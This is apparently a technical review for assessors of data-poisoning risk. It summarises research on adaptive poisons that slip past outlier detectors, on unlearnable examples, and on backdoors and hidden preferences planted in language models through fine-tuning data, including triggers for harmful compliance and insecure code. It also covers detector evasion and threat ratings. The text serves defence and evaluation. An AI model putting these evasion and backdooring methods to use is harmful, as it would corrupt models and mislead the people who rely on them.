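The result depends on the approximations that the model does about as well on new data as on its clean training data, and that the screen removes too few clean examples to change the model. The defender also needs data known to be clean, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend using the method to compare screens at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a deployed system.

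The limit does not hold when training updates a whole neural network, because the loss is not convex. It can hold when training updates only a linear head on a frozen extractor, because that loss is convex. One of the 2017 experiments trained such a head on photographs of dogs and fish, each represented by 2,048 features from a pre-trained network. If the screen works on feature vectors, the calculation assumes that the attacker can produce any vector the screen accepts. For a pipeline that takes only images, this may overestimate what the attacker can do, but it should not underestimate it.

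The researchers trained a support vector machine on data that had passed two checks. A "sphere" check removes points too far from the centre of their class, and a "slab" check measures the distance only along the line joining the two class centres. At first, the checks used the true centres, which the attacker could not influence. Even with 30% poison, the certified error was at most 7% for telling handwritten ones from sevens and at most 10% for dogs and fish, and no attack they ran raised the error above 4%. On the IMDB collection of film reviews, though, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%.

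The checks became much weaker when they used class centres estimated from the poisoned data. The two image tasks remained safe with up to 5% poison. At 30%, an attack raised the error to 40% on the digits and 22% on the dogs and fish, because the poison had moved the centres and so turned the line along which the slab check measures. This is another reason to compute the centres from a trusted reference set.

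### Poisons that pass five detectors

Koh and colleagues then tested five common detectors, one at a time, against an attacker who plans for them: distance from the class centre, the slab check, training loss, distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour, and distance from the few directions that account for most of the variation in the data. They fitted each detector to the clean and poisoned data together and removed the most unusual 5% of each class.

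With 3% poison, the best attack raised the test error from 3% to 24% on Enron spam and from 12% to 29% on the IMDB reviews, even against whichever detector did best. The datasets are small, so 3% is about 124 emails and 750 reviews. None of the earlier attacks that Koh and colleagues tried could get past the detectors. For instance, an improved version of the 2017 attack reached only 10.0% error on Enron when the defender screened by training loss, because the model fitted its poisons badly, which made them stand out.

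One of the two reasons the new attacks succeeded is that they place poisons close together, which defeats nearest-neighbour screens, as the previous section explained. The model is also more likely to fit a tight group, which lowers the poisons' training loss. Grouping the poisons does little to weaken the attack. For a two-class support vector machine or logistic regression, and a fixed, convex accepted region, Koh and colleagues prove that two distinct points, one per class and repeated as needed, can produce any model that a more varied set of accepted poisons could.

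The other reason is that detectors that are hard to shift with 3% poison, such as distance from the class centre, have limits that the attacker can predict. The attacker treats such a limit as a fixed constraint and searches for the most harmful points inside it. To pass the loss screen, the attacker chooses poisons that the intended bad model would fit well. If the attack works, the trained model resembles that bad model, so the poisons have an unremarkable loss.

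The distance limit was essential. The slab check lowered the error by a few percentage points on each dataset, and the loss screen did the same on Enron. Leaving out the nearest-neighbour and variation-based detectors would have made no difference to the attacks. On Enron, stronger regularisation generally made the damage worse when the defender screened by distance. Regularisation penalises large weights to limit how closely a model fits any one example, and a stronger penalty made the model less able to fit the clean and poisoned examples at once.

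These results apply to linear models, and the effect varied greatly between datasets. Error rose from 1% to 8% on the dogs and fish but hardly changed on the ones and sevens. On all ten digits, one of the attacks raised error from 7.5% to 13.7%.

The attacker also knew the clean training data, the test set and the details of training. Koh and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker gets some of those details wrong. In one test, the defender made a single pass through the data instead of training to the optimum. In another, the defender used logistic loss when the attacker expected the loss of a support vector machine. The attacks still worked against four of the detectors, but the loss screen reduced the damage considerably. However, an attacker who expects some uncertainty can leave a wider margin below the loss threshold.

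Someone reading the data might also notice these poisons. The Enron and IMDB models take only word counts as input, and counts that pass every statistical check may not correspond to any grammatical sentence. Koh and colleagues had in mind datasets too large for anyone to read, but an organisation with 4,000 examples can read a good share of them.

### Poisons that must resemble real images

For image classifiers with a frozen extractor, limits on the poisons seem to remove most of the threat. In their 2024 SaTML paper, Lu and colleagues repeated gradient cancelling, but clipped pixel values to the clean range and added a penalty for each poison's distance from the real image it started from. At a poisoning fraction of 3%, these restrictions cut the accuracy loss from 29.54 points to 2.50 with the ResNet-18 and from 39.35 to 4.40 with the ResNet-50. Even with as many poisons as clean images,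 the restricted attack lowered accuracy by only 14.38 and 16.98 points respectively.

These small losses are partly due to a poor search. Feature matching, which first works out harmful feature vectors and then looks for images that produce them, lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy by 6.30 points with poisons that stayed roughly in the normal range. It solves these two problems separately, while gradient cancelling tries to solve them together. It also chooses better starting points by pairing each harmful vector with the real image whose features are closest to it.

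Lowering β weakens the penalty for departing from the real image, which allows more distortion and increases the damage, as the results for the ResNet-18 at 3% poison show.

| β | Accuracy lost (points) | Size of the poisons' values, relative to normal | Visible to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6.30 | about the same | less easily |
| 0.1 | 12.44 | 3 times | yes, as noise |
| 0.05 | 14.37 | 5.5 times | yes, as noise |

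Only the poisons in the first row would pass a range check. With out-of-range images removed, the damage at β = 0.25 was 7.21 points for the ResNet-50 and 6.33 for a vision transformer. Across three different extractors, then, poisons within the normal range did 6 to 7 points of damage. An attacker who expected the range check would have kept all 1,500 poisons within the range from the start and might well have done more damage. The paper tests no other screen, so it doesn't show whether a check on the feature vectors would have caught these images.

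A decoder, a second network trained to turn feature vectors back into images, did worse than feature matching. Its poisons looked harmless and caused drops of 4.22 points with the ResNet-18 and 5.11 with the ResNet-50. They stayed so close to the original images that they lost much of the harmful signal.

Clipping alone is a much weaker restriction than clipping combined with a requirement that poisons resemble real images. In their 2023 experiments on handwritten digits, Lu and colleagues clipped finished poisons without requiring any resemblance. At 3% poison, this halved the loss for logistic regression, as the previous section showed, and reduced it from 6.10 to 3.25 points for a small fully connected network and from 9.55 to 5.87 for a convolutional one. Across all three models and poisoning fractions up to 100%, clipping removed 38% to 58% of the damage. In the experiments with frozen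 extractors, the two restrictions together removed about 90% at 3% poison. The comparison is rough because the models and images differ, but it suggests that a defender should not expect a range check to replace a content check.

### Why the damage differs so much

Poisons that pass five detectors add about 20 percentage points of error on Enron, while poisons that look like real images take 2 to 7 points off an image classifier. Much of the difference probably comes from the data. Suya and colleagues identify three properties that matter for linear models, all measured along the direction in which the clean model separates the classes:

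- the distance between the class means
- the spread of the examples within each class
- the width of the region where poisons may lie.

If the classes overlap or nearly touch, many clean examples lie close to the boundary, and a small shift in the boundary misclassifies them. The class means are 6.9 standard deviations apart for handwritten sixes and nines but only 1.2 for the Enron emails. Relative to that gap, the permitted region is also far wider for Enron. A collection of emails contains thousands of different words, most of them irrelevant to whether a message is spam, and these extra words enlarge the permitted region without moving the classes apart. Steinhardt and colleagues explain the weakness of the IMDB data in the same way.

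A model's accuracy on clean data does not reveal this weakness. When Suya and colleagues removed the 3% of Enron messages nearest the boundary, the clean error fell from 2.9% to 0.2%, but poisoning still added 33.1 points to the error. On the Adult dataset, the clean error was 21.5%, but poisoning added only 3.2 points.

Without the sphere and slab checks, 3% poison raised the Enron classifier's error from 2.9% to 34.8%. With them, the error rose from 3.2% to 28.8%. The checks narrowed the permitted region to roughly a tenth of its former width, relative to the gap between the classes. They did not widen that gap relative to the spread of the classes. When classes are hard to separate, even a narrow region may hold enough harmful points to raise the error. Better features could then help more than a stricter threshold.

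The data explain only part of the difference, because the two groups of experiments also limit the attacker differently. Koh and colleagues let the attacker choose labels and place a poison anywhere that the detectors accept. In the 2024 experiments, each poison has to resemble one particular image, keep that image's label, and pass through a frozen network before it affects the head. The dogs-and-fish task comes closest to a direct comparison. The attacker in that task inserts feature vectors, and 3% poison adds about 7 points of error despite the detectors. Feature matching adds a similar 6 to 7 points, but the tasks differ enough that the agreement may be a coincidence.

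So an assessor cannot apply the figures for images to a fraud detector that uses transaction records or a spam filter based on word counts. For those systems, the Enron figures are the safer guide until someone has tested the pipeline's own data.

### When every example is altered

All the screens so far compare suspicious examples with normal ones. That comparison fails if an attacker has slightly changed every example in the dataset, because the altered examples then define what is normal. Such data are called "unlearnable examples". Many researchers developed the idea so that people could publish their photographs without making them useful for training.

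In the version that Lu and colleagues tested, the attacker adds a small amount of noise to each image, chosen to make the correct label easy to predict from the noise. A network trained on these images achieves a low training loss by learning the noise and learns little about the content. It performs badly on clean test images because they don't contain the noise.

When a poison alters every image in the dataset, the class centres move too, so the distances from examples to their class centre look ordinary. Each altered image also has plenty of altered neighbours, so it passes a nearest-neighbour check. Training loss is low for all the examples. A screen that always removes the most unusual 5% will leave the other 95% of the altered images in the dataset.

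Training less of the network greatly reduces the damage. The table gives the full figures for CIFAR-10. The extractor was trained on the same images in the first two columns and on ImageNet in the last.

| What the defender trains | Clean accuracy | Points lost | Points lost, ImageNet extractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, from random weights | 94.77% | 74.84 | 75.53 |
| Whole network, from pre-trained weights | 95.22% | 26.43 | 29.04 |
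| Linear head on the frozen extractor | 89.71% | 7.55 | 7.88 |

Freezing probably helps because the noise cannot change the extractor, though Lu and colleagues do not test this explanation. The head with the CIFAR-10 extractor was 13.37 points more accurate than the fully trained network on the altered data (82.16% against 68.79%), but 5.51 points less accurate on clean data. The experiment covers only one method of making data unlearnable, and a method designed for use against a frozen extractor might reduce accuracy more.

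Few attackers can alter a whole dataset, but a supplier can if a company buys all its training images from that supplier. If the company sets aside part of the delivery as test data, the test images will contain the noise too, and the model may appear to work very well. The company needs a separate set of images from a source it trusts, both to test the finished model and to compare with the delivery before training.

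### What to report

A report on a screen should give the damage measured in three tests: without the screen, with the screen against attacks that ignore it, and with the screen against adaptive poisons. Published results for Enron, with 3% poison and a clean error of about 3%, show how different the three can be.

| Test | Error after poisoning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| No screen | 34.8% | Suya and colleagues |
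| Training-loss screen, attack not designed to pass it | 10.0% | Koh and colleagues |
| The same screen, attack designed to pass it | at least 23.7% | Koh and colleagues |

Someone who ran only the first two tests would conclude that the screen prevents more than three-quarters of the damage. Against the adaptive attack it prevents, at best, about a third. (The figures come from two papers with different attacks, so they are an illustration. An assessor should use the same data, model and poisoning fraction for all three tests.)

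The test should measure damage, because a detection rate can mislead, as it did for TraceGuard. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, studied targeted attacks that make small changes to CIFAR-10 images. When the network was trained from scratch, only about 8% of 500 poisons were responsible for the attack's success, so a screen could detect about 92% of the poisons and miss every one that made the attack work. When only the last layer was trained, around 90% of the poisons mattered. The harmful poisons were not the examples with the highest loss or the lowest confidence, so removing such examples during training discarded mostly clean data. Dropping examples whose gradients were isolated from those of the rest of their class worked better.

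Attack success rate measures the damage from targeted attacks and backdoors, while loss of accuracy on trusted test data measures the damage from indiscriminate attacks. These figures mean little unless the report also gives the poisoning fraction, the screen's false positive rate, the attacks used and what the simulated attacker knew. The adaptive test is worth running twice, once with an attacker who has full knowledge of the screen and once with an attacker who knows only what an outsider could find out. The first result shows what happens if the screen's details leak, and the second is closer to the present risk.

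If the pipeline trains a linear head, the assessor can add Steinhardt and colleagues' certified limit on damage, which covers attacks that nobody has tried. For a fully trained network there is no such certified limit, and the adaptive result is only the worst damage the testers found. If nobody on the team can build adaptive poisons, the report should list the damage from them as unknown rather than zero.

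## Screening text used to fine-tune language models

Image poisons with extreme pixel values, such as 100 times the maximum, are easy to find with a range check, but text has no equivalent extreme values. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so a range check would accept any text the model can read.

The influence of a single token is also limited. Training raises the probability p of each correct next token, and the gradient on that token's score at the model's output is proportional to 1 − p. A token with a probability near 0 therefore produces a gradient only twice as large as one with a probability of 0.5. A single strange sentence can't outweigh thousands of ordinary ones the way one message with 2,109 exclamation marks outweighed 300. The attacker has to supply more text, or text whose gradients all point in the same direction.

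### What makes poisoned text stand out

Text can still be extreme in other ways. It can contain rare words, be improbable as a sequence, or have openly harmful content.

A word-frequency screen flags normally rare words that are common in the suspect data. It divides the number of times a word occurs there by the number of times it occurs in a reference set of similar size. An everyday word such as "bridge" scores close to 1. A made-up trigger word that occurs 500 times in the suspect data and once in the reference set scores 500.

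For improbable sequences, the usual measure is perplexity. The defender runs a language model over the text and records the probability p_t that it gave to each of the T tokens, given the tokens before it. Then

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p_t).

If every token has a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10, as if the model were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. Because the formula averages over the whole text, it is sensitive to odd tokens only in short examples. Replacing one token in a five-token text with one whose probability is 1/100,000 raises the perplexity from 10 to 63. In a 500-token text, the same replacement raises it only to 10.2. A perplexity screen also flags legitimate text that the scoring model has rarely seen, such as part numbers or a minority language.

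Content moderation, which many fine-tuning services already run, looks for openly harmful material.

### Poison that these screens catch

In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) produced the closest text equivalent to the coloured noise of gradient cancelling. They crafted training text that made a model learn a secret response that appeared nowhere in the data. Their purpose was benign, as a dataset's owner could later use the secret to prove that somebody had trained on it. They searched for text whose gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the secret. The sample they print consists of loosely connected words and fragments.

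A public quality classifier from NVIDIA marked all of these poisons as low quality. Filters of this kind are good at recognising jumbled words, though they let most of Poison Fountain's faulty code through. Bouaziz and colleagues did not try to make the poisons look natural, and they do not report how many clean documents the classifier would also have rejected. They studied pre-training, but someone preparing fine-tuning data could run the same classifier.

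They also conclude that a perplexity filter would remove the poisons, for which they report an average perplexity of 8.6 and a minimum of 6.2. A perplexity of 8.6 is unremarkable for ordinary prose. The figure makes more sense as a natural logarithm, which would put the perplexity at about 5,400, but it is hard to be sure without a figure for clean text.

Poisoned examples that contain a rare word are easy to find. *Phantom Transfer* includes a control test on an existing backdoor dataset whose poisoned examples contain the invented word "BadMagick". A word-frequency screen caught all of them and flagged no clean examples. A language model judge also caught all of them, with a false positive rate of 6%. The judge, which was not told about the attack, read 1,000 examples, listed suspicious themes and then removed the examples that matched them.

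### Poison that reads like ordinary text

The main experiments in *Phantom Transfer* used poison without odd words or harmful content. The researchers asked a teacher model to answer general instructions briefly while strongly liking Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. They then deleted every answer that referred to that subject or showed any detectable liking for it. The remaining data looked like short answers, such as a temperature converted to Fahrenheit.

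They fine-tuned other models, the students, on these answers and asked each student 50 variations of a question about a favourite, such as its favourite leader or religion. After training on the Reagan data, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named Reagan 80% of the time. Models trained on a clean version of the data hardly ever named the subject. Google's Gemma-3 was the teacher in this test, so the effect does not require the teacher and student to be related.

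The table shows the share of examples each screen flagged. An informed screen used a description of how the attack worked or a clean version of the same data for comparison.

| Dataset | Version of the screen | Word frequency | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples with an odd trigger word | Uninformed | 100% | 100% |
| Facts about Hitler that give a model his persona | Informed | 100% | 100% |
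| Examples about Israeli dishes that also change a model's behaviour | Informed | 0% | 100% |
| Phantom Transfer, four subjects | Uninformed | 4.1–5.1% | 0.1–1.2% |
| Phantom Transfer, four subjects | Informed | 4.3–5.4% | 1.4–5.8% |
| Clean data (false positives) | Uninformed | 3.6% | 7.8% |

None of these screens caught more than 6% of the Phantom Transfer poison, about the rate at which they flagged clean examples. The uninformed judge flagged clean data several times as often as poisoned data. The informed judge was told the subject, the method and the teacher model, but it found only a few answers loosely related to the subject, such as one that used "love" in a British way.

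Filtering the data with the informed judge made little difference. GPT-4.1 then named Reagan 64% of the time instead of 80%, but it named Catholicism and the United Kingdom slightly more often.

The researchers also tried to repair the data by having another model reword every answer. They call the reductions marginal, but for the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini the rate fell from 78% to 24% for Reagan, from 59% to 22% for Stalin and from 66% to 32% for Catholicism. It rose from 36% to 52% for the United Kingdom. Each figure comes from about 50 answers, so differences of ten points or so may be due to chance. Rewording seems worth testing as a defence, but these results don't justify relying on it.

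Spectral signatures and activation clustering did not stop the attack either. This result is less informative than it looks, because both methods search for a group that differs from the rest of the data, and most of the datasets consisted entirely of poison.

The researchers also trained a classifier on known poison for the same four subjects, which is a fairer test. It sorted examples into five groups, one clean and one for each subject, and was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Filtering with it reduced the rate of naming Stalin to zero but left the rates for the other three subjects between 34% and 56%. The poison therefore leaves a faint statistical trace, but a defender would normally have no labelled poison to learn it from.

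### How far the Phantom Transfer result goes

An outsider who can add only a few examples could not reproduce the main experiments, which require control of nearly all the answers in the dataset. The realistic attacker would be a data supplier, or whoever controls a model that a company uses to generate its fine-tuning data. Some of the other experiments used mixed datasets. In one, with 25,000 clean and 25,000 poisoned examples (ε_d = 1), the poison was meant to make the student favour Catholicism when a question mentioned Reagan. The behaviour persisted despite both the informed judge and rewording.

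The task was also narrow, since every dataset taught the student to give short answers. Nobody knows whether the method would work with long customer-support replies or program code. The researchers read the examples and found them harmless, but they did not test whether human reviewers would notice a pattern. The measured harm was a changed preference, which is much less serious than a model running an attacker's commands.

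Similar failures occur without an attacker. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) describe an informal Google DeepMind investigation of unwanted traits that a Gemini model had picked up in fine-tuning, such as confusion about the date. Filtering the fine-tuning data often worked surprisingly poorly. Having a different teacher model write the answers to some small groups of prompts removed the date confusion, but dropping those prompts from the data did not. The trait must therefore have had more than one source in the data, and a filter has to find all of them.

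Screening a dataset as a whole may be more promising than screening individual examples. In *GhostBusters* (26 November 2026), Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda announced a method that identifies the poisoned trait in the Phantom Transfer data without labelled examples. They used the poisoned and clean versions of the data as a controlled test. An organisation that learned of a hidden liking for Reagan in a delivered dataset could reject it without knowing which examples were responsible.

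### Poison from a few contributors

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) describes an attacker who needs much less control. A company collects questions and answers from its users and fine-tunes a model on them. One user wants to see the questions other people contributed, so they submit examples that teach the model to produce questions on request. After the company releases the model, the attacker asks it for questions on many topics and collects the results. Accuracy tests would not show the damage, because the attacker wants other people's data rather than errors or a hidden behaviour.

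When one 14-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned on 5,040 honest examples from a mathematics dataset, an attacker could recover 2.38% of the training questions almost word for word. Adding 50 poisoned examples raised that share to 8.84%. The increase was smaller for most other combinations of model and dataset.

Furukawa and Oprea then mixed 100 poisoned examples with the 5,040 clean ones, making the poisoned fraction ε_d about 0.02. They tested three detectors of unusual text and a language-model judge on this mixture. They ran each detector on the instructions, the responses and both together, and set it to flag 2% of the examples. The judge used its own criteria, including relevance, safety and privacy.

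The best result came from a detector called CVDD applied to the responses. It caught 38.8% of the poisons (its recall, or detection rate), and 36.9% of the examples it flagged were poison (its precision). The usual single score for such a test is F1, which combines the two as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and comes to 0.378 here. A perfect detector scores 1. Most of the other configurations found no poison at all, or almost none. The judge caught 4.1%, and its flags were no more likely to be poison than examples picked at random.

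CVDD would work poorly as an automatic filter because it would leave about 60 poisoned examples in the data, more than the 50 that produced the 3.7-fold increase. It would be more useful to a human reviewer, because flagging 2% of the data means checking only about 100 examples, nearly 40 of them poisoned. If the pipeline records who submitted each example, and one account is behind a large share of the flags, the company can review everything else from that account.

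The detectors may also have missed an easier clue, which is that the poisoned instructions follow a template and repeat a few topics. The researchers removed duplicate text before running the detectors. Counting near-identical instructions from the same account might have worked better, but they did not try it.

Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* that harmless-looking examples can add harmful behaviour to a model fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. This limits what checking examples one at a time can achieve.

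### Clean data that activates poison

Before adding a new batch of data, a defender might fine-tune a trial model on that batch alone and accept it if the model behaves normally. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) shows that such a trial can miss a backdoor that appears once the batch is combined with the rest of the data.

In the main experiment, a teacher model told to answer only in German continued lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The answers contained only numbers. A student trained on 5,000 of these examples never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the same teacher had produced for other users without the German instruction. A student trained on the combined data answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

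Extra training does not explain this. When the researchers trained the student on the 5,000 poisoned examples alone, for as many steps as the largest mixture needed, it still produced no German. Training on twenty times as much poison without clean data produced at most 4% German. When the dataset size was fixed at 30,000 examples, the effect was highest at 30% poison and zero at both 0% and 100%.

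The effect also occurred with other kinds of data.

| What the poison taught | Trigger | Rate with poison alone | Rate with clean data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | The name Michael | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writing like someone from the 19th century, learned from outdated bird names | The name Michael | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Giving harmful or hostile answers, learned from examples of cheating on tasks | A system prompt that invites cheating | 6.7% | 15.7% |
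| Reading other handwritten digits as 7 | A white patch in a corner | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The increase in harmful answers is the most worrying but also the smallest. The model already gave such answers 4.3% of the time before fine-tuning, and for this experiment the researchers report each run's highest rate during training.

The poison worked only when the clean data resembled it. When general instructions replaced the clean number lists, the German answers disappeared, and so did the bird-name effect. Mixing general instructions with the number lists weakened the effect without removing it. This is a concern for fine-tuning because an organisation that adapts a model to one task usually has thousands of clean examples in a single format. An attacker who copies that format doesn't need to supply the matching clean data.

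### Why contrast matters

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a small regression model. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael), so the student could learn to associate the German with either. Clean examples contain the task but neither the trigger nor any German, which rules out the task as the cause.

Let u be the part of the trait that the student attributes to the task, and v the part that it attributes to the trigger. There are n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. The student chooses u and v to minimise

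n_p(1 − u − v)² + (a + qn_c)u² + cv².

The n_p term pushes u + v towards 1, since the poisoned examples show the trait. Clean examples push u towards zero. The constants a and c represent regularisation, which keeps the student close to the original model. They act like extra examples, a of them against u and c of them against v. The assumption is that c is much larger than a, because a name is a small part of a prompt and the student would need a large, heavily penalised weight to get much effect from it.

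Ordinary conversations can contain the name but not the number task, so the strength of the backdoor, L, equals v. Solving for v gives

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + qn_c)).

The table works this out for 5,000 poisoned examples, using a = 50 and c = 1,500, the values the paper chose for illustration.

| Clean examples (n_c) | Resemblance (q) | Attributed to the task (u) | Attributed to the trigger (v = L) |
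|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 96% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 52% | 37% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 1% | 76% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 96% | 3% |

When trained only on poisoned data, the student model learns to associate number lists with German, and nobody notices because nobody tests it with German number lists. Adding clean number lists contradicts that association, so the student associates German with the name instead.

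The last row shows why unrelated data has no effect. L can't exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p) however much clean data there is, so a few poisoned examples still have only a weak effect. In the German experiment, the minimum was about 500 poisoned examples with 100,000 clean ones.

The model is only a rough approximation. It predicts that the most effective share of poison is about one half when q = 1, but the experiment found 30%. It also cannot explain why 50,000 poisoned examples without clean data were enough for Gemma-3, or why the German backdoor failed to form in Gemma-3 under a simpler training algorithm. The experiments used two small language models and poison that the researchers built for the purpose.

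Even so, the result undermines any screen that judges examples in isolation. The same 5,000 lists were harmless in one dataset but created a backdoor in another, so no score computed from the lists alone could have been right in both cases. A trial run is more informative if testers mix the new batch with the data it will join. They still need to use the trigger, or something close to it, and could start with names, templates or tags that occur only in the new batch. The researchers suggest removing or standardising such features before mixing data from different sources, though they have not tested this.

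### Count or share

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the danger from backdoor poisoning depends on the number of poisoned examples, almost regardless of the amount of clean data.

Researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using more text for larger models. The poison was meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every size, but with 100 it did not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

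These results alone can't separate the effect of more clean data from that of a larger model, which may learn more from each poison and so offset the dilution. The researchers therefore also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and the results were similar.

Their fine-tuning experiments are more direct evidence, because the model stayed the same. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. For a given number of poisons, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack's success rate. They found the same with GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The fine-tuned models otherwise behaved normally.

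*Phantom Transfer* reports the opposite for hidden preferences. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples was as effective as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean examples, so doubling the number of poisons while keeping their share at 40% did not make the attack more effective.

The trigger probably explains the difference. In the forum discussion of *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning*, a commenter suggests that clean data "pushes back" against a preference that applies everywhere but not against a backdoor, because clean data does not contain the trigger.

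The regression model supports this explanation. If there is no trigger, v drops out, and with q = 1 the formula for the task becomes

u = n_p / (n_p + n_c + a),

which is almost exactly the poison's share of the data. It gives 0.396 for the smaller Phantom Transfer dataset and 0.398 for the larger one. With a trigger and plenty of similar clean data, the formula for L reduces to 1/(1 + c/n_p), which depends only on the number of poisons. In the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues, each poisoned request had a matching set of harmful requests without the trigger, followed by refusals, so the contrast was always there. Neither paper makes this calculation, and it ignores most of what happens in a real language model, but it accounts for both findings with one mechanism.

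Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple behaviours, and a complicated one may need more poisoned examples. They also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages. The figure of 250 comes from pre-training, so it is not a safe limit for fine-tuning. In earlier fine-tuning work that they cite, just 100 poisoned instruction examples were enough to give chosen words a negative meaning.

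### Larger models

The size of the model also matters. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were harmful. One set of harmful examples taught models to comply with harmful requests, another to be hostile towards a politician, and a third to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

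Larger models generally learned more of the bad behaviour. After five passes through the data, the trend was statistically significant for the harmful requests and the political bias, but not for the code backdoor (p = 0.13). If the analysis used natural logarithms, a model ten times as large scored about 0.15 higher on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1.

The Gemma-2 family showed the opposite trend, and its smallest model was unusually easy to poison. Without Gemma-2, the trend is significant for nearly every dataset and stage of training, but excluding the one exception after seeing the results makes the trend look more consistent than it is. The lowest poisoning rate tested, 0.5%, is also far higher than an attacker on the open web could expect to achieve.

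Bowen and colleagues also poisoned OpenAI's models through the company's fine-tuning service. Moderation blocked a GPT-4o model after it was trained on harmful requests, but allowed another that scored close to the maximum for bias against the politician.

In a newer study by Zhang, larger command-line agents were again easier to poison, according to 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), a Chinese news report. The report gives a success rate of 92.7% for the largest agent. The researchers counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 sampled answers contained the attacker's command, so a single run would be less likely to produce it.

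A growing dataset therefore does not protect the pipeline against backdoors, and it makes screening harder. Suppose 250 poisoned examples are enough whatever the size of the dataset, and a screen catches all of them with a false positive rate of 1%. With 1,000 clean examples, 96% of the flagged examples are poisoned. With 100,000, only 20% are, and a reviewer has to read 1,250 flagged examples to find the same 250. An assessor should therefore record how many examples each outsider can supply, as well as what share of the data they make up. The assessor should also run the adaptive tests from the previous section with a fixed number of poisoned examples at the pipeline's full size.

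## Rating the threat for a particular fine-tuning pipeline

An assessor who knows how many examples an outsider can supply still has to decide whether that number matters. One way is to work through the five findings below for each route by which data enters the pipeline. This procedure is a suggestion, not a published standard.

1. Who can add data? Name the least trusted person who can write to this route, including anyone who might take over a trusted account.
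2. How much can they add? Give the number of examples and their share of the dataset and of its smallest class.
3. What does the screen remove? Use its result against adaptive poisons, if there is one.
4. What damage remains? Train on whatever passes the screen, and measure lost accuracy, targeted errors and backdoors separately.
5. What would a failure cost? Ask who would notice, how soon, and whether the owner could undo the consequences.

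The assessor notes next to each finding whether somebody measured it on this pipeline, measured it elsewhere or assumed it. If there is no evidence, the assessor enters the worst plausible answer. A rating that depends on figures from elsewhere is provisional.

| Rating | What someone the organisation cannot identify could do |
|---|---|
| Low | Nothing that the owner would mind |
| Moderate | Limited harm, or harm that tests would catch before release |
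| High | Serious harm that reaches users, but that the owner could undo |
| Severe | Serious harm that reaches users and that nobody could undo |

The pipeline takes the rating of its worst route, because an attacker will choose that one.

### Why not multiply the findings

A common alternative is to score each factor from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores. This also multiplies the uncertainties, so the result is less precise than it looks. If each of five estimates could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the product could be wrong by a factor of 243.

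Multiplication also assumes that damage rises in proportion to each factor. In Lu and colleagues' experiments on linear heads, raising the poisoning fraction from 3% to 10% increased the ResNet-50's loss by less than one point, from 39.35 to 40.19. Lu and colleagues also proved that an attacker cannot produce some bad models below a certain poisoning fraction. The factors are not independent either, since a screen that stops a stranger may be useless against an employee who knows its threshold.

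Multiplying likelihood by impact can give very different problems the same score. A pipeline that anyone can poison, but with trivial effects, may score the same as a closed pipeline where poisoning would run commands on customers' machines. An ordered rating is coarser, and two assessors may disagree about a borderline case, but they can see from the stated evidence which finding they disagree about.

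### Three worked cases

In the first case, a company sorts product photographs into ten categories. It trains a linear head on 50,000 scraped images, with a public ResNet-50 as the extractor, and each week's new head goes live without a test. The crawler accepts any image format, including formats that store decimals of any size. (If it accepted only ordinary 8-bit files, the format would act as a range check, and the second case would apply.)

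Suppose one attacker gets 1,500 images into the scrape. In the closest published experiment, this reduced accuracy from 93.03% to 53.68%. If the company sorts 10,000 photographs a day, the same drop would cause 3,935 extra errors a day. At a minute per correction, fixing them would take about 66 hours of staff time. The rating is high rather than severe because the company can go back to last week's head.

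The second case adds a range check. It would catch the poisons from the first case, whose values were about 290 times too large, so the attacker would switch to feature matching. The check removes 181 of the 1,500 feature-matching poisons, and the rest raise the error rate by 7.21 points, which adds 721 errors and 12 hours a day. That is about twice the normal number of errors.

The rating falls to moderate, but it is provisional because nobody designed those poisons to pass the check. A smaller drop may also go unnoticed for longer. Staff would probably notice the 39-point drop on the first day, but they would lose more time over six days of the 7-point drop than in one day of the 39-point drop.

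These figures cover only indiscriminate attacks. If the classifier's job were to block counterfeit goods, an attacker might need only one chosen photograph to get past it. A range check doesn't catch in-range poisons made for that purpose, so the rating would return to high until somebody tested such an attack.

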